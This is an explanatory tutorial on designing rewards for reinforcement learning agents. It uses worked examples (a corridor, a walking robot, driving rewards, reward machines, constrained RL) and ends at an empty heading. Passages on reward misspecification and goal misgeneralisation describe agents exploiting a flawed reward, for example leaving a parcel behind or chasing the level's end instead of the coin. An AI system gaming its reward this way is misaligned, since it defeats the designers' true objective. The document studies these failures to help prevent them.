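# Designing and shaping rewards for robust reinforcement learning agents

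## What a reward does and what counts as robust behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to play backgammon and Go, control robots and fly stratospheric balloons.

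A reinforcement learning agent is not told which action was right, whereas a supervised learning program learns from examples that include the correct answer. This difference accounts for much of reinforcement learning's appeal. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer needs to know only how to rate solutions to a problem, not how to solve it, so an agent can become better at the task than any person, as happened in Go in 2016. However, the designer controls the agent's behaviour only indirectly. The agent learns whatever raises its total reward, and the reward function, the rule that calculates the rewards, may not reflect what the designer intended.

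### A corridor of four squares

In a small example, an agent moves along a row of four squares labelled A, B, C and G. It starts in A and can step left or right, but a step left from A leaves it in A. Entering G gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Every other step gives 0.

The square the agent stands on is the state, and the step it takes is the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "always step right" or "toss a coin". The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action (the dynamics), the reward function, and a discount factor.

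The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward that arrives k steps after the next one is multiplied by γ to the power k, and the return is the sum of an episode's rewards weighted in this way. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from A to G collects 0, 0 and 10, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If it bumps into the wall twice before setting off, the return falls to about 6.6. With γ = 1, both walks would return 10, and nothing in the training would favour the shorter one. The designer's choice of γ therefore affects which behaviour is rewarded most. Roy's rule of thumb is that an agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which makes 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In a corridor of a hundred squares, with γ still at 0.9, the same reward of 10 at the far end would be worth about 0.0003 at the start.

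The value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there onwards under a given policy. Under the best policy, which is to step right every time, the value of C is 10, because the very next step pays 10. The value of B is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Each figure is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the square to which it leads. Written for the best policy in general, this is the Bellman optimality equation,

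V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ V(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows s after action a (if chance plays a part, V(s′) becomes an average over the states that might follow). Values belong to a policy as much as to a place. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has values of only about 7.4, 5.2 and 4.3 in C, B and A.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Under the best policy, stepping right from B has a Q-value of 9, and stepping left has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Once an agent has the correct Q-values for the best policy, it only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

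The agent does not have these values at the start. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, begins with arbitrary guesses, say 0 everywhere, and after each step moves its guess towards the reward just received plus the discounted best guess for the next state. Suppose that the agent replaces each old guess outright and happens to walk straight to G every time. The first walk corrects only the entry for "right from C", which becomes 10. On the second walk "right from B" becomes 9, and on the third "right from A" becomes 8.1. The reward's effect on the guesses spreads back one square per walk, starting only once the agent has reached G by chance. That takes moments in a corridor but may never happen in a task of several thousand steps.

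A sparse reward, one that is zero almost everywhere, has this problem. A dense reward varies at nearly every step, so it signals partial progress. In the corridor, a designer could make the reward dense by subtracting one point at every step for each square of distance to G. Stepping right would still be the best policy, and the agent could start learning before it first reached G.

### What the designer chooses

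In principle a reward need only specify the task, but in practice designers often have to add hints about how to do it (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, 2022). Reward shaping means adding such hints to a task reward so that the agent learns faster. One form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged. Reward engineering is the wider job of choosing everything that defines what the agent is trained to do, including the terms of the reward, their weights, the conditions that end an episode and the discount factor. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) draws much the same line, with shaping as the supplement and engineering as the larger set of techniques, but notes that "shaping" is the most common name for all of it.

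The choice of algorithm also depends on the kind of action. The corridor is an example of discrete control, in which the agent picks from a finite list. In continuous control, the action is one or more real numbers, such as the torque on each joint of a robot arm. An algorithm that compares Q-values can easily check two actions but cannot check infinitely many. Dividing each torque into ten levels makes the list finite, but an arm with seven joints would still have ten million combinations to compare. For continuous control, Roy therefore recommends algorithms that represent and train the policy directly.

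A designer can also try to do without a written reward by using imitation learning, which trains a policy from an expert's demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues observe that it suits tasks a person can show more easily or more safely than describe in a formula. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state, by classification when actions come from a list and by regression when they are real numbers. Behaviour cloning has a known weakness called compounding error, in which small mistakes lead the learner into states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes.

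### Three meanings of "robust"

Engineers call behaviour robust when it still works under conditions they did not plan for. The word covers at least three properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

Most work called robust reinforcement learning deals with disturbances and changed physics. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the field as methods that cope with all the relevant uncertainty in the environment and in the information the agent receives. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a set of test environments, sorts disturbances by whether they affect the agent's observations, its actions, its rewards, or the dynamics. Examples of disturbances include a sensor that misreads, a motor that turns less than commanded, and a real floor that has less grip than the simulated one.

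Suppose the corridor's floor becomes slippery, so that one step in five leaves the agent where it stood. "Always step right" is still the best policy, and the value of A drops only from 8.1 to about 7.5. Now suppose someone crosses the wires, so that the command for right moves the agent left. The same policy pushes the agent against the wall forever, and the return is 0. The reward function is correct in both cases. Practice in corridors with normal and crossed wires, plus some memory of what the last command did, would have helped the agent in the second case.

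Designers supply such practice through domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics and disturbances during training. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) lists it among several ways to address the gap between training and use. Other methods change the algorithm. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) lists adversarial training, in which an opponent picks the disturbances, along with robust optimisation and game-theoretic methods, and notes that they apply when the disturbances stay within suitable limits. It is not clear that a special algorithm is always worth the extra effort. In the continuous-control tests of *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), the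 algorithms built for robustness did not consistently do much better than ordinary ones, though this is only one set of tests and not a recent one. Changes to dynamics and observations hurt agents more than changes to actions, which every agent withstood to some extent. The reward contributes to robustness indirectly. A designer can penalise the agent for walking close to an edge, for example, to encourage a margin of safety, but the agent still needs training conditions in which it can learn to keep that margin.

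Robustness to errors in the written reward is a separate property. It also differs from robustness to a noisy reward signal, which *Robust Gymnasium* counts among the disturbances. If noise changes the reward of 10 for entering G sometimes to 9 and sometimes to 11, the errors average out over many episodes. An error in the reward function is the same every time, so it does not average out, and more training only makes the agent better at acting on it.

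Suppose the designer wants the agent to carry a parcel from A to G. The agent gets a third action, "pick up", which takes one step, but the designer specifies only the reward of 10 for entering G. Picking up the parcel first gives a return of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, and leaving it behind gives 8.1, so the best policy under the written reward is to leave it behind. This mismatch between the written reward and the true objective is called reward misspecification. An agent that scores high on the written reward while doing badly on the true objective is reward hacking. Training this agent on slippery floors would make it reach G more reliably, but still without the parcel.

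Roy explains that such gaps are common because a designer writes the reward function with particular scenarios in mind, and an agent exploring a large environment reaches others where the same function is counterproductive. Fixing the function is also difficult, because the effect of a new term depends on how rewards accumulate, on discounting and on competition with the existing terms. Of the design choices, the reward function and people's checks on the resulting behaviour affect this kind of failure most directly. Demonstrations can also help, since an expert who always carries the parcel conveys something the designer forgot to include in the reward.

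The remaining failures occur when the reward is right and the dynamics are unchanged. In the training corridor, G is always at the right-hand end, so "go to G" and "go right" produce the same steps and the same return of 8.1. We therefore cannot tell from the reward earned there which one the agent has learned. If G is later at the left-hand end, an agent that has learned "go right" walks away from it.

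Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent gets 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else, so the written reward matches the goal of getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They trained further agents with the same reward but with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomising just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further.

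Their other experiments show that agents can also learn to pursue features other than position. In one maze, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials. This is hard to call a mistake, because the training reward did not specify whether colour or shape mattered. In another maze, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agent routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when it correlates with the intended one in training and is either simpler or gives more frequent feedback.

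This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes it from incompetence by requiring that the system still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. A better model should reduce the agent's blunders, but if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal, a better model can also make it pursue that goal more effectively. A remedy for changed physics may therefore do nothing for a misgeneralised goal, or may make things worse. In CoinRun, the design choice that mattered was the variety of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a learning algorithm with a different built-in preference among solutions might also help.

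An engineer can often tell these cases apart by checking how much reward the agent earned. The agent that left the parcel behind earned the full 8.1, which suggests that the reward function is at fault. The CoinRun agent and the agent with crossed wires both earned little, but the CoinRun agent crossed the level skilfully, while the other stood pushing at a wall. Langosco and colleagues formalise this last distinction. They count behaviour as goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of the intended reward and is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for an arbitrary policy.

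A designer must decide how much of robust behaviour to write into the reward and how much to leave to the training environment, the algorithm or demonstrations. Extra reward terms can state more of the true objective, but the designer can get each of them wrong. Varying the coin's position during training fixed the CoinRun agents with little effort, but only because somebody knew that the position was what needed to vary. An algorithm can prepare an agent for the worst disturbance in a given range, but it has no information about the parcel. Demonstrations contain that information, at least for the states that the expert visited.

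## Stating the task as a reward

A designer has to decide what counts as success and express it as a number. This is easy for some tasks. In a board game without draws, a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else makes the expected return, without discounting, equal to the probability of winning. In a maze, a reward of −1 per step until the exit makes the return equal to minus the time taken. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends rewards like these because a person can understand what the return means.

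Knox's example of a bad choice gives a reward of 1 for every step towards the exit and 0 for any other step. In the corridor of four squares, an agent could walk back and forth between A and B forever. With γ = 0.9, this earns a discounted return of about 5.3, while walking straight to G earns only 2.7. Knox advises measuring the outcome and leaving the agent to find out how to achieve it.

### Which tasks fit into a reward

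Stating a task as a reward assumes that a suitable reward exists. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces this assumption to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward signal.

A reward can always express a goal that is one particular deterministic policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for each action that does not makes that policy optimal. But the designer would already need to know the policy to write this reward.

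*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines broader kinds of task, such as a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of policies. It considers only Markov rewards, the kind most algorithms assume, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. For each kind of task, it proves that there are cases no Markov reward can express.

In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may go in any direction but must keep to the one it chooses. A smaller example shows why a reward fails to capture this kind of task. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, can turn left or right in each, and must turn differently in the second room than in the first. The reward should make both left-then-right and right-then-left optimal. But then left and right are both optimal in each room, so left-then-left is optimal too, even though the task forbids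 it.

The reward in the second room cannot depend on what the agent did in the first unless the designer adds that earlier choice to the state. Any task with a condition such as "the same as before" or "only after" needs this kind of memory. Reward machines, which are small automata that track a task's progress, provide it in an organised way.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward, if one exists, for a small environment with known dynamics. It compares the acceptable policies with others that differ from them in a single action, then solves a set of linear inequalities for a reward that ranks the acceptable ones highest. The researchers ran it on randomly chosen tasks in environments with a few states and actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. The exact proportions are a poor guide to practice, because random sets of policies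 are not much like the tasks that people want done. More important for robustness, they found that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them. A designer who has checked a reward in one simulator therefore still needs to check it in the next.

Bowling and colleagues approached the hypothesis from the other side and asked what a person's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. They found five conditions, which are jointly necessary and sufficient under their interpretation of the hypothesis. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice:

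- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth condition concerns time. Placing the same step t in front of two possible futures must multiply the difference in their value by a fixed factor, γ(t). When all five hold, the value of a step followed by a future h has the familiar form

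u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step. The discount need not be the same for every step.

These conditions require a designer to accept exchange rates between goals. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. With a single reward, some number of minutes saved must be worth some small increase in the chance of a crash. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that rewards cannot represent goals whose values a person regards as impossible to compare or to measure on one scale. A designer who would accept no extra risk, however much time it saved, needs a constraint as well as a reward.

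Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, work out the consequences for three common kinds of task. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones, because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy.

A single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It cannot express "safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker", except in degenerate cases. It also cannot express "make the lowest score as high as possible" or "maximise speed once safety reaches a set level". A very large weight on safety only approximates strict priority, and Skalse and Abate leave open how much can be lost through such approximations.

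Risk aversion raises a similar problem. Suppose one policy reliably gets a return of 5 and another gets 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but the designer may want the reliable policy. In economics, the usual remedy is to rescale the payoffs so that large ones count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can rescale the return this way while preserving the order of all conceivable trajectories (full sequences of states and actions in a run). The designer can only multiply the return by a positive constant or add a constant, and neither changes which gamble is preferred. In a particular environment, a different reward may still work. If each payoff comes once, at the end of a run, the designer can replace the reward of 11 with 8, which lowers the gamble's expected return to 4. But that takes detailed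 knowledge of the environment, and the new reward may not work in another one.

The last kind of task depends on what the agent could do. "Always be able to return to the start" requires the agent only to keep the option of going back. In one known environment, the designer can list every state from which return is impossible and penalise those. No single reward expresses the instruction in all environments, unless the instruction makes no real difference. This limits robust design in particular. An agent that avoids states close to danger should cope better with an inaccurate simulator than one that avoids only the danger, but which states are close depends on the dynamics. Skalse and Abate note that specialised algorithms exist for some tasks of each kind, so a designer who recognises one early can avoid a futile search for the right weights.

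### Endings, discount and time step

A reward can express many tasks, but the designer can still specify them wrongly, because episode endings, the discount and the length of a time step also affect which behaviour earns the most reward.

A walking robot's goal is 20 steps away. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and +10 for reaching the goal, and a fall ends the episode. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns −20 + 10 = −10, while falling on the first step returns −1. The robot does best by falling immediately, because the fall ends the step penalties. To make walking better, the designer must add a penalty of more than 9 for falling.

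This threshold changes with the rest of the specification. If the controller runs twice as fast, the same walk takes 40 steps and returns −30, so the penalty must exceed 29. With γ = 0.9, the original walk returns about −7.4, and a penalty of 6.5 is enough. If a fallen robot keeps receiving −1 per step until a 100-step limit, falling at once returns −100, so no penalty is needed. The threshold also depends on the robot's skill. If the robot reaches the goal four times in five and otherwise falls on the tenth step, attempting the walk has a higher expected return than falling at once only when the penalty exceeds 11.25.

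A designer might try to prevent falls by adding an alive bonus, a reward for each step the robot stays upright. Suppose a bonus of 1 per step replaces the step cost, and the episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. Walking to the goal now returns 20 + 10 = 30, while standing still returns 100. A robot that cannot see the clock can do no better than stand still, though one that can see it could earn 110 by waiting beside the goal and stepping in at the last moment. Walking promptly to the goal beats standing still only if the bonus is below 0.125 per step.

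The step cost and the alive bonus differ only by a constant 2 per step, yet they lead to opposite faults. According to Knox, multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best policies, but adding the same number to every reward can change them unless all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. The lengths can differ when reaching a goal or falling ends the episode early.

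The discount factor γ applies at each step, so how quickly future rewards lose weight in real time depends on the length of the step. In Knox's example, a driving agent acts every 100 milliseconds. With γ = 0.99, a reward keeps 10% of its weight after about 23 seconds and 0.1% after about 69 seconds, so events a minute away have almost no effect. Halving the time step to 50 milliseconds halves both durations unless the designer also replaces γ with its square root.

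Knox therefore recommends no discounting when specifying a task that has a natural end. The learning algorithm may still use a discount for stability, but the designer should judge the resulting policy by its undiscounted return. He also distinguishes real endings, after which there is no future reward, from interruptions, such as a limit on computing time. When training interrupts an episode, the algorithm should still include the estimated value of the last state so that it doesn't treat the interruption as a real ending.

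### What an audit of driving rewards found

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines how researchers handle these choices in practice. It reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studies ten of them in depth, largely through correspondence with their authors.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions. Four of them detect faults in the reward: shaping that isn't guaranteed to be safe, a ranking of trajectories that people would reject, a risk tolerance that people would reject, or a loophole that the agent can learn to exploit. The other four detect warning signs. A reward may omit an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort, or count one twice, as when separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both cover damage to the car. It may also have been designed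 by trial and error, or the description of the problem may be incomplete.

To check the ranking, the researchers compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate the totals, without discounting, for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash earned more in seven of them. In a simplified version from Knox's lecture, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, for a total of 3, while the parked car earns 0.

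The two rewards that had passed also proved flawed when checked for risk. For each reward, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving became worse than staying parked. One of the two, designed for crossing intersections, gave 1 for a success and −10 for a collision, with a small penalty per step. Apart from that penalty, ten successful crossings make up for one collision. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old before staying parked became the better choice. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world standards should not apply to it.

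These results describe the rewards, not the driving that agents learned from them. A completed journey would normally earn more than a crash, so a capable agent has no reason to crash on purpose. The fault matters when the agent drives badly or meets conditions it cannot handle, because the reward then gives it too little incentive to stop.

If the collision penalty is heavy, an agent that crashes often early in training may learn that the best option is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

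The researchers judged that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. Some rewards encouraged staying in the middle of the lane, and one penalised lane changes, which would discourage the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the ten publications studied in depth used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the reward for the task itself.

All eight publications whose authors described their design process had used trial and error. The designers wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied. Knox reports in a lecture that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward the same way, so driving is not unusual. A reward designed this way may come to suit one algorithm and one length of training. Still, Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the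 driving rewards, and they think trial and error may be the reason. They object mainly to changing the definition of the task so that a particular algorithm can solve it, and consider revision appropriate if the agent's behaviour shows that the reward measures the wrong outcome.

Only one of the ten publications fully stated its reward function, discount, ending conditions and time step. These omissions matter because readers can't tell, for example, whether the walking robot's fall penalty of 10 is large enough without knowing the discount, ending conditions and time step.

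### Checking a reward by hand

Knox says there are no established best practices for designing a reward, but he sketches a procedure. The designer picks the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure and finds a quantity for each that adds up correctly over the steps of an episode. A weighted sum of these quantities is the first draft of the reward. The designer then adjusts the weights until ranking example outcomes by their returns matches how a person would rank them.

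For the walking robot, four trajectories are enough to find a fault. The table uses the original step cost of 1, no discounting and a limit of 100 steps.

| Trajectory | Rank by hand | Return with fall penalty 10 | Return with fall penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in 20 steps | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Reaches the goal in 40 steps | 2 | −30 | −30 |
| Stands still for 100 steps | 3 | −100 | −100 |
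| Falls on the first step | 4 | −11 | −101 |

A penalty of 10 exceeds the threshold of 9, so the quick walk has a higher return than falling. But a robot that can only manage the slow walk still gets a higher return by falling. The penalty must exceed 99 for all four returns to be in the right order.

Knox recommends ranking gambles as well as certain outcomes. Suppose that when the robot tries to walk, it either reaches the goal in 20 steps or falls at once. With a penalty of 100 for falling, trying to walk beats standing still if the chance of success exceeds about 1.1%. If the designer wants the robot to stand still unless that chance is at least 90%, the penalty has to be 909. The designer must also make sure that the algorithm doesn't change this number. Some algorithms clip each reward to between −1 and 1, which would make falling at once the robot's best option again.

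The same check would have caught the missing parcel in the corridor, since leaving the parcel behind earned more than delivering it. The method depends on the designer thinking of the right trajectories to compare. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) offers practitioners a metric for how well a reward is aligned. Involving people outside the field may also help. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that people without AI expertise preferred to specify goals but could specify and interpret rewards equally well.

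Sometimes no choice of weights ranks the trajectories correctly. Each pair of ranked trajectories gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and a computer can quickly check whether any weights satisfy them all. If none do, the designer has to measure another outcome, add memory to the state, or remove one of the requirements from the sum and impose it as a constraint.

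## Adding stages, rules and limits

Reward machines give an agent a memory of what it has already done, and constrained reinforcement learning turns a requirement into a limit.

### A machine that remembers the stage

A robot might have to fetch a key, then open a door, without ever touching lava. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to write rewards for staged tasks like this. A reward machine is a finite automaton, meaning it is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them when certain events occur. The designer lists the events and supplies a labelling function, which detects them after each step. The machine's current state determines which reward applies.

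| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Key | Has key | 0 |
| No key | Lava | Failed (episode ends) | 0 |
| Has key | Door | Done (episode ends) | 1 |
| Has key | Lava | Failed (episode ends) | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine where it is and earns 0, so touching the door without the key achieves nothing.

The robot now starts on the middle square of three in a row, with the key on the left, the door on the right and lava below. Stepping right from the middle earns 1 if the robot has already visited the left square and 0 otherwise. This reward depends on history, so it is not Markov. A deterministic policy that sees only the current square must always take the same action in the middle. If it goes left, the robot never reaches the door, and if it goes right, the robot arrives without the key, so the return is 0 in both cases.

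Adding the machine's state to the observation splits the middle square into two states. The best action is left in "middle, no key" and right in "middle, has key". The state now includes the stage of the task, so the reward is Markov again and the Bellman equation applies. With γ = 0.9, the values are 1 for "middle, has key", 0.9 for "left, has key" and 0.81 for "middle, no key". Q-learning and other standard algorithms work without changes.

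The agent now has more states to learn about, up to the number of environment states times the number of machine states. It can offset some of this extra learning by using the machine's table to learn from one step as if the machine had been in other states. When the robot touches the door without the key, it earns 0, but the table shows that the same step would have earned 1 with the key, so the robot can learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning. They found that methods that use the machine's structure needed less experience to learn in both discrete and continuous control.

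A machine with one state can express any Markov reward. A machine with more states can also express the reward for the earlier task of turning differently in the second room than in the first, because its state can record the first turn. No machine with finitely many states can express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how often the agent has visited a square.

### Writing the rules as formulas

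Drawing an automaton by hand becomes tedious as rules accumulate. Linear temporal logic lets the designer write a formula instead, using operators such as □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and X ("at the next step"). The key task becomes

□¬lava ∧ ◇(key ∧ ◇door),

or "never lava, and at some point the key, and from then on at some point the door".

A program can compile this into an automaton by tracking which part of the formula remains to be satisfied. At the start, the whole formula remains. Once the robot has the key, the remainder is □¬lava ∧ ◇door, and once it has opened the door, only □¬lava is left. If the robot touches lava before opening the door, the formula is false whatever happens next. Each different remainder becomes a state, and the events become the arrows between states. The designer then attaches a reward of 1 to opening the door and ends the episode there, which gives the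 machine in the table.

Some formulas only forbid things. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses automata that recognise every way of breaking such a rule. The automaton's size depends on the rule. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One rule requires it to surface only with a diver aboard, never run out of oxygen and never get hit, which takes 5 states. Another requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes more than 30 states because the automaton has to count the steps.

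A precise formula can still state the wrong rule. For one gridworld, Goodall and Belardinelli describe a rule that an agent reaching a square marked B must stay there for one more step. They print it as (¬B ∧ XB) → XB, which means "if the agent is not on B now and is on B at the next step, then it is on B at the next step". This is true of every possible run, so an automaton compiled from it would never detect a violation. The formula is probably a misprint, since the automaton they list for the rule has four states.

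### When the event detector is wrong

Both tools depend on the labelling function detecting events correctly. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that receives a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The robot estimates a 60% chance that one square contains gold, but the square contains pyrite. If the detector reports gold whenever the estimated chance is at least 50%, the robot digs there, records the machine's state as "has gold" and carries worthless pyrite to the depot. The mistake also affects every later estimate of the machine's state, because each estimate builds on the one before.

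Keeping a probability for each machine state can also fail. After one dig on the 60% square, the robot should believe that it has gold with probability 0.6. If it treats a second dig on the same square as independent evidence, its belief rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and a third dig raises it to 0.936. The correct belief is still 0.6, because all three digs depend on the same guess about the same square. Li and colleagues warn that such correlated errors can lead to dangerous behaviour. One of their remedies is to predict the machine's state directly from the robot's whole history. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) suggests that a robust policy might dig on many different squares before going to the depot.

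In Li and colleagues' set-up, the training reward comes from correct labels, which the robot lacks only after training. If the designer calculates the reward from the faulty detector as well, delivering pyrite from that square earns 1 in training, which gives the agent an incentive to keep doing it.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that detector errors also lead to incorrect reward machines when a program learns them from experience. Their method looks for a short machine that explains the recorded runs, giving most weight to the runs whose labels are least uncertain. It learns a new machine whenever the agent produces a run that the current machine probably gets wrong. They report that agents trained this way performed about as well as those with handcrafted machines, and better than those that used a recurrent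 neural network as memory.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A reward machine can express that lava ends the task, but not that the agent may spend at most 1% of its time there. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits of this kind. The designer writes a cost function alongside the reward and asks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected cost and d the limit. A common approach combines the two into a single quantity,

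J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

in which λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on cost. Training alternates between improving the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)).

The step size η sets how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while the policy is under it, but never drops below 0.

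A delivery robot can take two routes. The shortcut has a return of 10, but 40% of its steps are on wet floor. The detour has a return of 7 and stays dry. The limit on the share of steps on wet floor is 0.1, and η is 10. Before each update, the robot finds the best route for the current penalty weight.

| Update | λ before | Shortcut, after penalty | Detour | Route chosen | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
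| 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 | Shortcut | 0 + 10 × 0.3 = 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.8 | 7 | Shortcut | 3 + 10 × 0.3 = 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.6 | 7 | Shortcut | 6 + 10 × 0.3 = 9 |

At a penalty weight of 9, the shortcut is worth only 6.4, so the robot switches to the detour. This puts it under the limit, so the weight falls to 8 and then 7. At 7 the shortcut is worth 7.2, the robot switches back, and the weight jumps to 10. From then on the weight repeats the cycle 10, 9, 8, 7, and the robot takes the shortcut one time in four.

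The average cost over this cycle is exactly 0.1, but none of its policies achieves the highest return possible within the limit. If training stops when the penalty is 7, the robot always takes the shortcut and incurs four times the allowed cost. If it stops at any of the other three points, the robot always takes the detour. The best solution is to take the shortcut on a random quarter of deliveries, for a return of 7.75. A fixed penalty can't single out this mixture, because the robot always takes the shortcut when the penalty is below 7.5 and the detour when it is above 7.5, and at exactly 7.5 both routes score the same.

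### Fixed weights and constraints in a video game

Roy tested how fixed penalties perform as the number of rules grows. In a simulated arena with continuous control, a game character has to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time. It must also stay out of lava and avoid running out of energy, each 99% of the time. The agent receives a rule's penalty at each step that breaks the rule. Roy tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

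With only the marker rule, all seven penalties produced agents that obeyed it, and many of these agents also navigated well. Adding the lava rule made 49 combinations, two of which produced an agent that obeyed both rules and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. Lava interferes with the route to the goal much more than the marker does. The agent ignores the lava rule if the penalty is too low and neglects the goal if it is too high. Seven values per penalty is a coarse grid, and Roy acknowledges that expert knowledge or a better search could help. However, the number of combinations still multiplies with each new rule.

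For the constrained version, Roy used a cost of 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so the designer can directly set a limit such as "in lava at most 1% of the time". With other kinds of cost, researchers have sometimes had to train an unconstrained agent first to find a sensible limit.

The constrained agents learned to navigate while obeying any one of five rules within 3 million steps. With all five rules at once and 10 million steps, they obeyed the rules but failed completely to reach the goal. Roy then added a constraint requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and the agents learned to do both. They learned faster when the multiplier for this success constraint could also increase the weight of the main reward, which gave them feedback on partial progress. In a larger and more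 realistic game world, an agent with four rules and this addition also succeeded, after up to 50 million steps.

Constraints reduced one kind of tuning because Roy could state the limits directly instead of searching for penalty weights. The search with three penalties used just over a billion training steps in total, while five runs of the final constrained method used 50 million. However, each constrained run was longer than the runs in the search, and the agents with five rules needed a success constraint that the agents with fixed penalties never had. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the multipliers.

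### Unstable multipliers and impossible limits

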